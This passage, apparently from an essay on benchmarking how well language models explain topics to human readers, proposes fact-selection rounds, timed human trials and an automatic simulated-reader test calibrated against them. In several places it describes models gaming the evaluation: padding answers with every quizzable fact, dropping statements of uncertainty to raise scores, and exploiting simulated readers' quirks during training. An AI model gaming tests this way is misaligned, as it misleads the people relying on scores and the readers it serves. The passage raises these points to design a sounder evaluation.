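A second round can test how well the model selects facts. The organisers give it the reader's question and a long file of verified facts, most of them irrelevant to the reader. For the gardener, the file might include the history of hydrangeas, their diseases, pruning and soil chemistry. After reading the model's answer, she has to decide what to buy and say when to expect blue flowers. Suppose readers' normalised gain on the questions that matter is 0.50 when the model gets only the relevant facts and 0.35 when it has to select them.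 Poor selection then accounts for the difference of 0.15. Neither round tests whether a model can draw out facts that the user forgot to mention. Testing that requires a live conversation like those in the UK medical experiment.

Developers will also train for the test if customers start to follow its results. This would be welcome if a model could score well only by helping people understand new topics. The organisers can come close to that by keeping the questions secret and replacing the topics every round. But a developer could still train a model to state every fact that a quiz might cover. Soós and colleagues warn that optimising for such questions could sacrifice nuance and scientific caution. Measuring reading time would reveal some of this padding, and application questions are harder to prepare for than recall questions. The organisers should also ask how certain a finding is, so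 that a model can't improve its score by leaving out doubts.

Training against simulated readers is riskier, since a model could learn to exploit their quirks. The evidence that such training can help people is tentative. Soós and colleagues used a simulated reader to select training examples, and people learned slightly more from the system trained on them than from a strong alternative, at least by normalised gain. But the two systems also differed in other ways, so the selection may not have caused the improvement.

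Human trials are slow compared with the pace of releases. Bean and colleagues took almost eight weeks to collect their data, from 21 August to 14 October 2024, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in about two months. Organisers can avoid much of the delay by preparing the fact sheets and questions and recruiting readers before a release. A small trial might then take days, which would still be too slow for a developer who wants to compare dozens of versions during training.

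### A routine test with periodic human trials

A cheap automatic test could be run between human trials. For every new version of the model being tested, a small language model would read the explanations, note a few facts and answer the questions from those notes, with "I don't know" as an option. The test could also count rare word combinations, which slow human readers down, and record the length of each text. None of these measurements is reliable alone, but a human trial can be used to decide how much weight to give each one.

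Suppose a trial with eight models found that

predicted human gain = 0.10 + 0.5 × simulated gain,

and that predictions for models left out of the calculation were typically off by 0.08. A new version with a simulated gain of 0.30 would have a predicted human gain of 0.25. If the current version reached 0.50 with real readers, the developer could reject the new one without recruiting anyone. A version with a simulated gain of 0.70 would have a predicted human gain of 0.45, which is too close to 0.50 to call. Only people could settle that comparison.

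The typical error of 0.08 must be measured on models that weren't used to fit the formula, preferably from a different developer. Otherwise the test might only be detecting the style of a few companies' models. Eight models also provide little data for fitting a formula, so the first few human trials should include as many models as the organisers can afford, both weak and strong.

The organisers would repeat the human trial regularly, perhaps every six months, and sooner if a new model writes very differently from earlier ones. Each trial should include a few older models, so that the organisers can tell a change in the models from a change in the readers or the questions. Before each trial, they would publish the automatic test's predictions. If these were no more accurate than assuming that all the models were equal, the organisers would have to withdraw the automatic rankings until they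 had a formula that worked.
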